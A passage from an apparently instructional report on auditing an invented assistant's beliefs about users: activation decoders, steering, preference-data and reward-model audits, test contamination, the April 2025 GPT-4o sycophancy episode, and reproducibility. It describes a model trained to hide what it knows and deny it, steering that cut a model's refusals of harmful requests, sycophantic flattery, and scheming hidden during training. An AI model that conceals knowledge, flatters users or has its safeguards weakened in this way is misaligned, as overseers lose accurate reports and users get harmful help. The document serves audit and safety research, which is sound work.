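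The researchers trained decoders to read the model's beliefs about users from its activations. Each decoder, based on the method in *LatentQA* (2024), is a language model that answers written questions about another model's activations, such as "What is the user's gender?" It can handle traits that were not in its training data, while a probe works only for the trait it was trained on. Training was much more intensive than for a probe, using about 79,000 synthetic examples for one model and 110,000 for a larger one. On real conversations whose participants had stated their gender, the decoder was right 61 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent when the researchers asked the model directly. The decoder agreed with the model's revealed belief more often, 73 percent of the time, and did so more often than a probe trained on the participants' true gender. This is the pattern we would expect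 if the decoder reads the model's belief rather than the user's actual gender.

Revealed beliefs are hard to measure in ordinary conversations, though. When Choi and colleagues asked models for a story about the user, the main character was almost always female. They found only two requests that avoided a heavy bias, one for an imaginary Wikipedia summary of the user's life. Both worked only for gender and only on the smaller of their two models. A decoder also brings back the problem of the floor. Activations carry much of the wording, and a capable decoder may itself infer the trait from that wording. Garg cites earlier research that found this with powerful probes.

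### When queries find more

Decoders have since become more general. *Activation Oracles* describes models that answer any written question about activations, and tests them on tasks such as uncovering facts that a model conceals. Even with tools like these, a reviewer who can see inside a model may not always learn more than one who can't.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) give a reason to doubt this in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They trained an open model, Gemma 2 9B, to answer questions as if it knew the user's gender but to deny knowing it when asked. They made one version for women and one for men. A smaller language model acted as auditor and had to name the gender, so guessing would be right half the time.

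When the auditor asked directly, two methods that used only the model's output text succeeded more than 90 percent of the time. Methods that read activations also did better than plain questioning, but by a smaller margin. Depth of access did not determine whether a method worked, since other output-only methods were largely ineffective, and so was adding random noise to the activations.

Cywiński and colleagues say the internal methods did worse because the model can refuse a direct question about gender without using that information, so the fact appears in its activations during only some of its answers. One internal method also sometimes produced words for both genders, which could mislead the auditor. The internal methods were more useful on everyday questions whose answers depended on the user's gender. The same readings taken from the model before its extra training gave no benefit,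 which suggests that the signal came from the hidden knowledge. A reviewer who wants to read Tansy's belief about schooling should therefore take readings while Tansy is answering a question about bleach and limescale remover, not only when someone asks about schooling.

The two successful methods are "black-box" in that they need no activations, but they require more control over the conversation than an ordinary chat account may allow. An agreement that grants only normal use of the product could exclude them.

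The researchers caution that their results may not extend far. The auditor worked from a single answer, and a person or a capable model might have uncovered the secret through a longer conversation without any special method. The researchers tried a limited set of techniques, and their models learned the secret in one short round of training. Knowledge that develops over long and varied training may be spread more widely through the network and be harder for internal methods to find. The training data can also distort the results. In an earlier draft, the researchers had not mixed in unrelated conversations, and internal methods looked unrealistically good on a companion model that was hiding a secret word.

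The task was also narrower than Tansy's. The auditor had to find one fact that was the same in every conversation, while Tansy would have to form a new estimate of each user. The study compared ways of finding out what a model knows, but it did not test whether changing that knowledge would change an answer. No output-only method can test that with the prompt fixed. The study is a good reason to try queries first, but they don't replace steering.

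### Changing a belief

The simplest way to steer is to find the difference between two averages. The researcher takes the average activations for conversations in which the model believes the user is in one group, subtracts the average for the other group, and adds the result to the model's activations while it answers:

*h*′ = *h* + α(*m*₁ − *m*₂)

Here *m*₁ is the average for the target group, *m*₂ is the average for the other group, and α sets the strength. If α is too small, it has no effect, and if it is too large, the answers can turn into nonsense.

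Holmov and colleagues compared how often the model's multiple-choice answer about the user changed when they applied this method to the full activations, to their 128 numbers, and in random directions.

| Model | Via the 128 numbers | Full activations | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

The random column is essential because more than a quarter of Qwen3-8B's answers changed even when the researchers pushed its activations in a random direction. A reviewer who reported only the 38 percent would overstate how much the belief affects the answers. A negative result can also mislead, since someone who steered Llama only through its full activations might have concluded that its beliefs about users were almost impossible to change.

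The comparison probably makes the new method look better than it is. Training rewarded the method for reproducing answers to multiple-choice questions about the user, and the test used the same kind of question. The test did not measure how well the method changes ordinary advice. Holmov and colleagues give a few examples of such changes, such as a different film recommendation.

Steering one belief can also change others. On Llama, the researchers' measure for the other 12 traits changed 37 percent of the time on average. Some of that may be reasonable, since a model steered to believe a user left school early may also revise its estimate of their income. But an effect attributed to steering education could then come from a changed belief about income, age or something else.

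The study's clearest behavioural evidence concerns refusals. Llama-3.1-8B refused 98 percent of a set of harmful requests. After the researchers shifted its belief about the user's intentions from hostile towards harmless, it refused 62 percent of the same requests. Random changes of the same size lowered the rate to 87 percent, as did changing its belief about the user's gender. So about 11 points of the 36-point fall could come from disturbing the model at all, which leaves roughly 25 points for the change in its belief about intentions.

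The direction named after that belief may not measure exactly that belief, which is a question of construct validity, as it would be for a questionnaire. The directions for harmless intentions, trust in AI, tolerance of errors and a friendly manner were almost the same, with an average similarity of 0.91 on a scale where 1 means identical. A harmful request is also strong evidence of bad intentions, so the direction might partly represent how dangerous the request is. The experiment does show that an internal change can weaken a safety behaviour while the wording of the request stays the same, although it covered only one fairly small model at a single layer.

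A model's beliefs can be easier to read than to change. Choi and colleagues found that a decoder could often read a trait from the activations of one middle layer, but that they could reliably steer the model's behaviour only with decoders that used every layer. Failing to steer a model is therefore weak evidence that a belief has no influence on its behaviour.

Evidence from steering doesn't depend on a high probe score. Garg's text baselines show that Chen and colleagues' accuracies could come from the wording, but wording doesn't explain the false answer about flights to Hawaii, because the researchers kept the question the same and changed only the activations. The steering evidence is limited, though, because they tested only 30 questions for each trait.

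### Steering Tansy

Steering can test the developer's statement directly, because it changes what Tansy takes the user to be while the prompt stays the same.

The team first checks whether the cues from the paired test affect Tansy's belief. It reads the activations for the 400 pairs in which a warning was needed and applies the probe trained on Tansy's own guesses. In 340 of these pairs, the version with the less educated cue scores as less educated than the other version. So the cues do affect the belief, but not in every pair.

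For the steering test, the interpretability researcher takes the volunteers' messages, matched by topic, and calculates the average difference in Tansy's activations between messages whose writers it guessed had left school early and messages whose writers it guessed had a degree. She adds this difference only once. Holmov and colleagues tried strengths of up to nearly twice the typical size of Llama's activations, which may be far from anything a real conversation would produce. On 100 separate questions, adding the difference once changes Tansy's guess about schooling 70 percent of the time and leaves its answers fluent. The team looks at warnings only after this check.

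It sends the 400 questions with no cue about the user and switches off the randomness in Tansy's answers, so each question needs only one answer per setting. It sends each question once without steering, once with steering towards "less educated", and once with each of 39 random changes of equal size. That makes 16,400 requests, which take just over three days at the agreed limit.

| Change to the activations | Answers without a warning, of 400 | Share |
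|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 10% |
| Towards "less educated" | 56 | 14% |
| Random, average of 39 | 42 | 10.5% |

The highest count for any random change is 50. If the education direction were no different from a random one, it would have had a 1 in 40 chance of having the highest count, so the result meets the agreed error rate of 5 percent. Disturbing Tansy accounts for about half a point of the rise, and the other 3.5 points need another explanation.

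Steering may make Tansy's answers plainer, and the automated grader may miss more warnings in plain answers, which could skew the counts. The toxicologist and the pharmacist therefore check all the answers from the unsteered and education runs and a sample from the random runs, without knowing which run each answer came from. The table gives the corrected counts.

The rise in missing warnings could also come from a change in Tansy's guess about income, since steering towards "less educated" changes that guess 30 percent of the time. To test this, the team runs the questions again, steering towards "low income" strongly enough to change the income guess just as often. Warnings are missing from 44 answers this time, or 11 percent, so income is unlikely to explain most of the rise.

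Unlike the paired test, the steering test uses the same words in both runs. If the steered answers lose their warnings because they are shorter, the belief still causes the loss by shortening the answers. Together, the two tests support the behaviour claim because they show that the cue changes the belief and the belief changes the warnings. On this evidence, the developer's statement is false as worded.

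The team can't conclude that the belief explains 3.5 of the 6 points in the paired test, because the 3.5 depends on how strongly the researcher steered Tansy, and a cue in a real message may have a stronger or weaker effect. To learn how much of the gap depends on the belief, the team can take the less educated versions, where 15 percent of answers lacked a warning, and steer Tansy towards "more educated" while it answers. If the share fell most of the way to 9 percent, and random changes left it near 15, most of the gap would depend on the belief. If the share hardly moved, and the steering had clearly changed Tansy's guess about schooling, the team would have to look again at the wording. Neither result would explain why Tansy connects little schooling with fewer warnings. To find that out, the team needs to see what Tansy learned from.

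## What training data and development records show

Tansy's reviewers look for the cause of the missing warnings in its preference data, which they can now read on the developer's premises. They also ask for the development records that show how the developer collected and used the data.

A reviewer can't reliably answer the following questions from the finished model, even with full access to its weights.

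| Question | What to ask for | Why the model isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Whose preferences did the system learn? | The number of raters, their backgrounds and how the developer recruited them | The model's behaviour blends the choices of many people |
| What did the developer tell the raters? | Every version of the rating guide, with dates | A rater who likes short answers and one who follows an instruction to prefer them make the same choice |
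| Which traits of an answer did training reward? | The preference data, the reward model and a list of any other reward signals | The model reflects all the signals at once |
| Had the system already seen a test? | A search of the training data | A model can benefit from having seen a test without being able to recite it |
| Did the developer know of a problem? | Internal test results, testers' comments and launch decisions | The weights contain no record of who knew what |

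Charnock and colleagues place much of this information in their highest level of disclosure, which includes details of the contractors who supplied human data, full internal test reports and "controlled querying" of datasets. At the lowest level, an evaluator may get only the developer's own statements about its internal tests. OpenAI, for example, told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own. Tlaie and Farrell also call for controlled access to training data lineage, the record of where data came from and how the developer processed it.

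### How to audit preference data

Tansy's preference data contains 240,000 comparisons (an invented figure, like all of Tansy's). Someone who read one a minute for eight hours a day would need 500 days to finish. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, present a way to summarise such data without deciding in advance what to look for. An audit that uses it has five steps:

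1. Draw a sample that suits the question. Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths problems, because correctness may decide those choices whatever the style of the answer.
2. Describe how the two answers in each pair differ. The researchers convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then expresses the difference using, on average, four of 32 features. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words, such as "uses emojis". The researchers keep the description only if it also fits other pairs.
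3. Estimate which features predict the choice. The model is Pr(A chosen) = σ(α + β*z* + γℓ), where *z* is the strength of the feature in answer A relative to answer B, and ℓ is the difference in length. If β is above zero, raters tended to choose answers with the feature, after allowing for length.
4. Check whether β differs between groups of raters.
5. Compare the results with the reward model's scores, to see which of the raters' preferences it learned.

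The second step can reveal a problem before anyone looks at the raters' choices. If both answers in every pair contain a warning, the data can't show what raters think of warnings.

Movva and colleagues applied their method to seven public datasets. The table gives some results for four of them. Each figure is how many percentage points the predicted chance of raters choosing an answer changes when the answer has the feature, with length held constant.

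| Dataset | Raters favoured | Raters disfavoured |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold type (+19) | Refusing the request (−31) |
| HH-RLHF | Direct advice in place of clarifying questions (+7) | Expressing uncertainty or deflecting (−14) |
| PRISM | A neutral, formal tone (+9) | Declining to give an opinion on a controversial topic (−14) |
| Community Alignment | Practical steps in place of abstract advice (+17) | Emphasising sustainability (−34) |

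In the LMArena examples where the refusal feature was strongest, the refused requests were typically for sexual or otherwise harmful content, and raters nearly always chose the answer that complied. HH-RLHF's raters instead favoured refusing violent or illegal requests. Many developers combine the two datasets, and so train on contradictory evidence of what people want.

The examples suggest that raters marked down answers for raising sustainability when it had little to do with the question. One answer recommended thrift shops to someone who had asked for elegant outfits for a formal event. Indifference to the environment seems a less likely explanation, since 75 percent of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model trained on these choices might still mark down sustainability where it matters. Because the size of an effect doesn't show why raters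 chose as they did, an auditor has to read some of the pairs behind every large effect.

Community Alignment also records raters' country, age, gender, education and politics. Preferences for prose over lists, and for practical suggestions over ethical or philosophical reflection, varied with education. Individuals differed too. Most raters preferred lists, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18 percent preferred paragraphs, a preference that an average across all raters would hide.

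To measure how much the readable features capture, the researchers trained a reward model on each dataset and calculated how far it beat chance at predicting choices. The features achieved 67 percent of that improvement on average, but the share was 93 percent for LMArena and 30 percent for HH-RLHF. An audit of HH-RLHF by this method would therefore miss most of what a reward model could learn from it. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) instead uses a language model to propose general principles that explain the choices. Movva and colleagues found that 28 of its 50 principles predicted choices, compared with 43 of 50 features from their own method. They also found the principles broader and the features more specific, so an auditor with time could use both.

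### What the reward model learned

Reviewers can also query a reward model directly. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open reward models to score every word and word fragment in their vocabularies (about 128,000 to 256,000 items each) as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

Two models from the same developer gave quite different rankings. One ranked "love" and "wonder" highly, while the other ranked "freedom" first. One gave its lowest scores mainly to slurs and words for violence, and the other to fragments of computer code. Both also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals".

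Christian and colleagues then compared the models with people, using 1.8 million choices by 12,515 visitors to a website that ranks things, people and ideas. The average correlation between the models' rankings and the visitors' ranking was 0.29. Visitors ranked "Black people" about 200th of more than 7,000 items, while the models ranked the term about 6,600th on average. The researchers suggest that training against harmful answers may have caused this gap, because words for these groups often appear in the answers that raters reject. They could not confirm this because the models' training data was poorly documented. A reviewer with the data could count how often each term appears in chosen and rejected answers, and read the answers for context.

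Some biases may predate the ratings. Reward models usually start as general language models, and Christian and colleagues found that those built on the same language model had more similar rankings, even after allowing for their performance on a standard benchmark. The visitors to the website were not a representative sample, and Movva and colleagues doubt that one-word answers reveal much about ordinary requests. A reviewer should also score full answers to realistic questions.

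The wording of the raters' task may matter too. The reward models' scores for "worst" were not the reverse of their scores for "best", and some answers scored well or badly on both questions. Christian and colleagues suggest that asking raters only which answer is better may make reward models less sensitive to differences between bad answers.

### What Tansy's raters preferred

Tansy's team uses a language model to find the 30,000 comparisons that concern household dangers, and the toxicologist and the pharmacist check a sample of its decisions. The team then draws 2,000 of these comparisons, all with the necessary warning in only one of the two answers. Half of the questions are worded simply and half formally.

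| Wording of the question | Rater chose the answer without the warning | Same, in pairs of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 620 of 1,000 (62%) | 224 of 400 (56%) |
| Formal | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 168 of 400 (42%) |

When questions were simply worded, raters preferred shorter answers without warnings. Length explains some of this preference, but a gap of 14 points remains when the paired answers are similar in length. The 95 percent confidence interval is about 7 to 21 points, or somewhat wider if the same raters judged many of the pairs.

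The rating guide may explain the gap. Its current version tells raters that a simple question deserves a short answer, and gives an example answer with no warning. Raters judged 240 of the simply worded pairs under an earlier guide that lacked this advice, and chose the answer without the warning in 110 of them (46 percent). Under the current guide they did so in 510 of 760 (67 percent). Their choices may therefore reflect the developer's instructions more than their own preferences. The developer recorded the raters' age and country but not their schooling, so the team can't find out whether raters with little schooling chose differently.

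The reward model learned the same pattern. The team writes 200 questions, each in a simple and a formal version, with two answers to each version that differ only in whether they include the warning. The developer then returns the reward model's scores. The answer without the warning scores higher for 116 of the simple versions but only 60 of the formal ones.

This may also explain the steering test result. According to the team's probe, Tansy represents the writer as less educated for 80 percent of the simply worded questions in the sample and 15 percent of the formal ones. Preference training would then have rewarded Tansy for leaving out warnings mostly when it represented the writer that way.

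### Why showing the cause requires retraining

All of this makes the ratings a likely cause, but other explanations remain. Tansy may have learned from ordinary text to give brief answers to plain questions, before it was trained on any ratings. The developer also used a separate reward for brevity during preference training.

The developer has kept a copy of Tansy from just before preference training, so the team runs the paired test on it. The warning is missing from 44 of the 400 less educated versions and 40 of the 400 more educated ones, a gap of 1 percentage point, compared with 6 in the finished Tansy. Most of the gap seems to have appeared during preference training. That makes ordinary text a less likely explanation, but it doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the brevity reward.

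To separate them, the developer would have to return to the saved copy and repeat the preference training without the 12,000 ratings of simply worded safety questions. It would also have to train one version with all the ratings and another without 12,000 other ratings chosen at random, because removing any data can change a model. Since training involves chance, the developer should train each version several times. If the gap shrinks only when the suspect ratings are missing, those ratings are a cause. The developer estimates this would take six weeks, longer than the whole review, so the team will report the ratings as a suspected cause.

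Movva and colleagues ran a smaller experiment of this kind. A reward model trained on the LMArena ratings chose correctly on only 8.9 percent of a benchmark's safety questions, where guessing would get 25 percent. The researchers took the 1,000 comparisons that most clearly paired a refusal with an unsafe answer, reversed the raters' choices and retrained the model. The retrained model scored 46.2 percent on safety, with no measurable loss elsewhere. The improvement shows that those ratings affected what the model learned. But reversing a rating trains the model toward the opposite choice, so the experiment doesn't show what removing the ratings would have done. The model was also small, with about 3 billion weights, and retraining a full assistant costs far more.

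### When a test is in the training data

A test is contaminated if the system was trained on its questions or answers. Psychological questionnaires are particularly vulnerable because many are public, along with their scoring rules and discussions of what a good score looks like. A model trained on text about a sexism test may give the approved answers without treating men and women any more equally. This could be one reason questionnaire scores predict models' behaviour poorly, though a reviewer would need the training data to check.

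A reviewer can search the training data for exact sentences from a test, then for close paraphrases and translations, and finally for the scoring rules. Finding the test shows that the model could have learned from it, but not that this changed its score. The reviewer can check for an effect by writing new questions that measure the same trait and comparing the results. A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence, because it may have missed a paraphrase. A reviewer with only black-box access can ask the model to complete a question from the test, but a model that fails may still have learned from the test.

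Tansy's developer may have contaminated its own test. The team sends the developer a script that looks for the 300 test questions among the example answers used to train Tansy. The developer runs it and returns the matches. The script finds 120 of the questions, nearly all paired with an example answer that includes a warning.

| Developer's test questions | Warning given to the graduate | Warning given to the early leaver |
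|---|---|---|
| Found in the training examples (120) | 118 (98%) | 118 (98%) |
| Not found (180) | 161 (89%) | 158 (88%) |
| All (300) | 279 (93%) | 276 (92%) |

Tansy warned both groups equally often on the familiar questions. On the other 180, the gap is 1.7 points, still well below the 6 points in the team's test, so contamination explains only a little of the difference between the two tests. The familiar questions also raised both rates, so the developer's published percentages overstate how often Tansy warns either group.

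### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A failure at OpenAI shows why a reviewer might need development records as well as data. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI noted that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that one default personality could not suit them all. A post on OpenAI's community forum quotes the company admitting that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

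OpenAI's fuller account of 2 May 2025, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues had already found that raters were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views.

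OpenAI's tests of the update before launch gave mostly good results, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, and some worried about the change in its tone and style. But nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and OpenAI's launch checks didn't test for it. OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong.

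An outside reviewer who could only query the model could have discovered the flattery by asking the old and new versions the same questions. Neither queries nor white-box access would have revealed that OpenAI had added a reward signal, that testers had been uneasy, or that the company had weighed their unease against favourable user data.

The episode also shows why there is rarely a yes-or-no answer to whether the developer knew about a problem. OpenAI had discussed sycophancy as a risk for some time, and its testers had given a vague warning, but it had not measured sycophancy in this update. A reviewer should report what each group knew and when. In Tansy's records, the team finds a message from a rater who asked whether to prefer a short answer that left out a safety warning. A supervisor replied that brevity came first. So at least one supervisor had heard of the problem, but nothing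 in the records suggests that the people who published the developer's statement had.

OpenAI's account is limited evidence. The company chose what to disclose, called its explanation an early assessment, and reported no experiment in which it retrained the model without the new signal. It is also unclear how new that signal was. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, took the May account to mean that OpenAI had never used such a reward before, but the April account describes thumbs ratings as part of how it teaches its models. Training records from earlier updates would show whether OpenAI had already used such a reward.

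### Reviewing data that has to stay private

Preference data can contain real users' questions, and a rater's choices may reveal their politics or religion. If the raters are contractors, they could lose work because of an audit. Tansy's developer therefore replaces raters' names with codes and removes personal details from the questions. The team does not report results for groups of fewer than 20 raters, and agrees with the developer that nobody will use the audit to judge an individual rater's work.

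In a reading room, reviewers can look at raw examples and notice things they hadn't thought to search for, such as the example answer in the rating guide. But they can't read 240,000 comparisons, so they also rely on queries the developer runs for them, as it did for the contaminated questions.

The results of such queries are reliable only if the developer runs them on the right data. Before sending any queries, Tansy's team asks for a digital fingerprint of the dataset, a short code that would change if anyone altered a single rating. The team also compares the number of ratings with the number in the training logs. A matching fingerprint proves that the data hasn't changed since the developer made the fingerprint, but not that Tansy learned from this data. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method, could one day let a developer prove how it used a dataset without revealing the contents.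 Charnock and colleagues expect that such tools will need to become more efficient before developers can rely on them at scale, and note that secure enclaves still require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

If a developer has deleted old rating guides or never recorded who its raters were, even full access will not recover that information. The reviewer can ask former staff or raters what they remember, but should label their answers as recollections. Anyone who plans to review a product every year should agree with the developer early about which records to keep.

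### Third-party assessments of training runs

Most reviews look at a finished model and work backwards, as Tansy's did. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (July 2026) argues that outsiders should also examine how a model develops during training. The concern is scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. A model might show signs of scheming midway through training and hide them by the end, so tests of the final version could miss them. Apollo Research is very uncertain about this but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

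The proposal describes three types of assessment:

- In a checkpoint evaluation, the evaluator tests copies of the model saved at different points in training. The developer can run the tests itself and return the results, or give the evaluator direct access, which allows follow-up questions.
- In a data inspection, the evaluator examines example answers, reward models and records of what the model did during training.
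- In a process review, the developer shares a log of each change it made during training and what prompted it. A developer that repeatedly trains away worrying signs may end up with a model that only looks better, even if every individual change was reasonable.

Apollo Research admits that nobody yet knows how to do this well, and that developers have little reason to give deep access to evaluators who have had no chance to learn. It suggests starting with an old training run, whose secrets are less valuable, or with a narrow slice of a run. To define the slice, the parties would choose two saved copies of the model that are close together in training but behave very differently, and the evaluator would see only the data used between them.

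The evaluator could also write instructions for a language model that grades the training data, and have the developer run it and return the scores. Apollo Research thinks improving those instructions will almost certainly require some raw data. The developer could share only the highest-scoring examples, or those on which different graders disagree.

The proposal should not delay releases, because the work can be done while training continues. Apollo Research has an interest in the idea, since it hopes to carry out such assessments itself, and it argues only for using them to detect scheming. Still, the methods suit a review of how a system models people. Tansy's team has already used a simple checkpoint evaluation to find when most of the warning gap appeared. With several copies saved during preference training, the team could find the interval in which the gap grew fastest and request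 only the ratings used then, which would leave far less private data to inspect.

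## Checking that a finding can be reproduced

Everything that Tansy's reviewers have found comes from one team working for a few weeks. The 6-point gap in warnings might be a fluke, a mistake in the team's code or a peculiarity of its questions, and no single rerun can check for all three.

### Repeating, reproducing and replicating

| Check | What happens | What success rules out | What could still be wrong |
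|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | The same team runs the same test again | A one-off result from chance or a passing fault | A mistake the team makes every time |
| Reproduction | Another team runs the same test from the written record | A result that depends on steps nobody wrote down | Flaws in the questions, or in any code the new team reuses |
| Replication | Another team tests the same claim with new questions or new participants | A result that holds only for the original questions or people | A poor definition, if both teams use it |

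These names follow ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020). ACM, a society for computing researchers, swapped its definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated" that year to match other fields, so older computing papers may use them the other way round. Reviewers should therefore state who reran what instead of relying on the label.

A team should at least repeat its own test. ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* describes repeatability as something to expect of any well-controlled experiment. Tansy's team sends its 400 pairs again, which takes two days. This time the warning is missing from the answers to 57 of the less educated versions and 35 of the more educated ones, a gap of 5.5 percentage points. The repeat makes a temporary fault an unlikely explanation, but it provides almost no evidence about other questions.

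Reproducing a finding by reanalysing the stored answers needs no access to Tansy, but collecting new answers does. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) describes SCORE, a project in which 865 researchers checked claims from social and behavioural science papers. When they repeated the original analysis on the original data, they got precisely the same result for 54 percent of 143 papers. The figure was 77 percent when the authors had shared both data and code, and 11 percent when the researchers had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. Careful authors may also be more willing to share, so sharing probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

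Other analysts might reasonably make different choices with the same data. SCORE had at least five analysts rework each of 100 papers in their own way, and 74 percent of the reanalyses reached the original conclusion. A second analyst could count Tansy's warning as missing if any of the ten answers lacked it, instead of only if more than half did, and see whether the gap remains. Work like this depends on the original data. *How High Is 0.6?* could calculate text baselines for older probes only because the conversations were available.

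Replication was the hardest test. SCORE tried to replicate 164 papers and succeeded with about half. The effects in the new data were less than half as large as in the originals, with an average correlation of 0.10 compared with 0.25. The papers date from 2009 to 2018 and do not concern AI, so these figures don't carry over to Tansy, but they are still a reason to expect that a second team will find a gap smaller than 6 points.

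Probes can fail the same way. Holmov and colleagues trained probes on stated cues, and those probes failed on natural conversations. Repeating the test with stated cues, however many times, would not have revealed this. A replication of Tansy's study of what people do after reading its answers needs new participants, perhaps in another country.

### What the record must hold

Most published test results would be hard to reproduce. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 reported results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5 percent lacked at least one basic detail needed for a rerun, such as the temperature setting. For 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5 percent threshold in about half of cases.

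Research papers are little easier to reproduce. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) found only five of 69 software engineering studies fit for reproduction. The researchers partly reproduced two of the five and fully reproduced none. Common obstacles were missing scripts, poor documentation and models that the provider had withdrawn.

A second team needs the following from Tansy's reviewers:

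| What to record | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Model version, provider and the date of every run | Nobody can tell whether a new result comes from a new model |
| System prompt | An instruction such as "keep answers short" could explain the missing warnings |
| Settings, including temperature, length limit, filters and saved notes | A lower length limit could cut off a warning at the end of an answer |
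| Every input and output, in order | Others can't regrade the answers or find the day when something broke |
| Exclusions, with reasons | Dropped answers could create a gap or hide one |
| The grader's version, its prompts and every grade, including those by people | A change in the grader looks like a change in Tansy |
| Analysis code, in the version the team used | Others have to guess how ten answers became one result |
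| For white-box work: layer, token position, data split, and the direction and strength of any steering | The second team reads different activations, or tests a probe on its own training examples |

A token is a word or word fragment, and the token position is where in the text the researcher reads the activations. Holmov and colleagues, for example, read them at the last token of each conversation. They divided about 58,000 conversations into 50,000 for training, 1,000 for adjusting the method and 7,000 for the final test.

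Much of this list matches *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union. The guidance is mainly for tests of ability and leaves out tests of how a model tends to behave, which Tansy's reviewers are running, but its advice on records applies just as well to those tests. It also recommends labelling each log with the purpose of the run, so that nobody later mistakes a trial run for a final one.

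The team should test the record while it still has access. Tansy's engineer gives the record to the security adviser, who took no part in the paired test, and asks her to rerun 20 questions without help. Anything she has to ask about should be added to the record.

### Why reruns differ

Even with a complete record, the second team won't get identical answers. A language model usually picks each next word at random, in proportion to the probabilities it has calculated. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which the same version gave a different answer 2.8 and 7.0 percent of the time when asked the same question again.

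Setting the temperature to zero reduces noise by making the model always choose the most probable word. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against doing this for that reason alone, because it changes what the test measures. A model that usually answers a true-or-false question correctly 60 percent of the time will always be right at temperature zero, and one that is usually correct 40 percent of the time will always be wrong. Tansy's steering test used no randomness, so its counts show that the belief matters but don't measure how often users would miss a warning.

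Setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee the same answer either. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*). Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show how this can change a sentence. On one set of hardware, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. On another, it gave "have" 46.65 percent and "know" 46.64 percent, and the rest of the answer was different.

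Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size (the number of requests handled together). On a competition maths test, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. For two models that don't reason at length before answering, the standard deviation was under 2 points. Using more digits in the calculations eliminated nearly all of the variation.

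Reviewers rarely control the conditions under which a model runs. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a server may add numbers in a different order depending on which other requests share the batch, so an answer can depend on how busy the service is. Fixing the random seed, the number that determines a program's "random" choices, doesn't prevent this. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes exact repetition as a solvable engineering problem, though it slows the system somewhat, so a reviewer can ask the developer for it.

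This problem can affect the steering test because it used one answer per question. The 39 random changes ran on the same servers, so their counts include some numerical noise. But the count for the education direction comes from a single run, so the team runs the education setting five more times and reports the range.

A more serious difficulty is that the model may have changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites work by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. Between the two tests, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that after an unannounced update, a developer's published documents may describe a model that users no longer get.

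Reviewers can watch for such changes cheaply if they can see the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 commercial connections to language models over more than four months, using one-token answers. The researchers detected 37 likely changes. A year of hourly checks would cost 14 cents at GPT-4.1's prices. Tansy's agreement fixes the model version, but the team runs a similar check every morning in case someone updates it by mistake.

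A language model used as a grader can change too. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment with GPT-4o as the grader. The effect averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June, although the researchers had requested the same dated version of GPT-4o. The researchers call an unannounced update the only plausible explanation, but a fault elsewhere in the system could also produce exact zeros, and this is a single case. Tansy's team can guard against both problems by regrading 200 stored answers before each rerun. If the grades have changed, the problem lies with the grader rather than Tansy.

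Memory of earlier chats is a particular risk in a review of user models. If Tansy saves a note that the user left school without exams, and the same account then sends the version that mentions a dissertation, the second answer reflects both cues. The team therefore uses a fresh account with no saved notes for every conversation and sends the versions in random order. This makes the test repeatable, but the result may not hold for people with a year of saved notes.

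### How many independent questions there were

The confidence interval for Tansy's gap, 2.1 to 9.9 points, was calculated as if the 400 pairs were independent. But the team had written 40 templates, such as "Can I use X after Y?", and filled each with ten combinations of products. If Tansy drops the warning for one combination, it is more likely to drop it for the other nine, so the 400 pairs contain less information than 400 independent pairs would.

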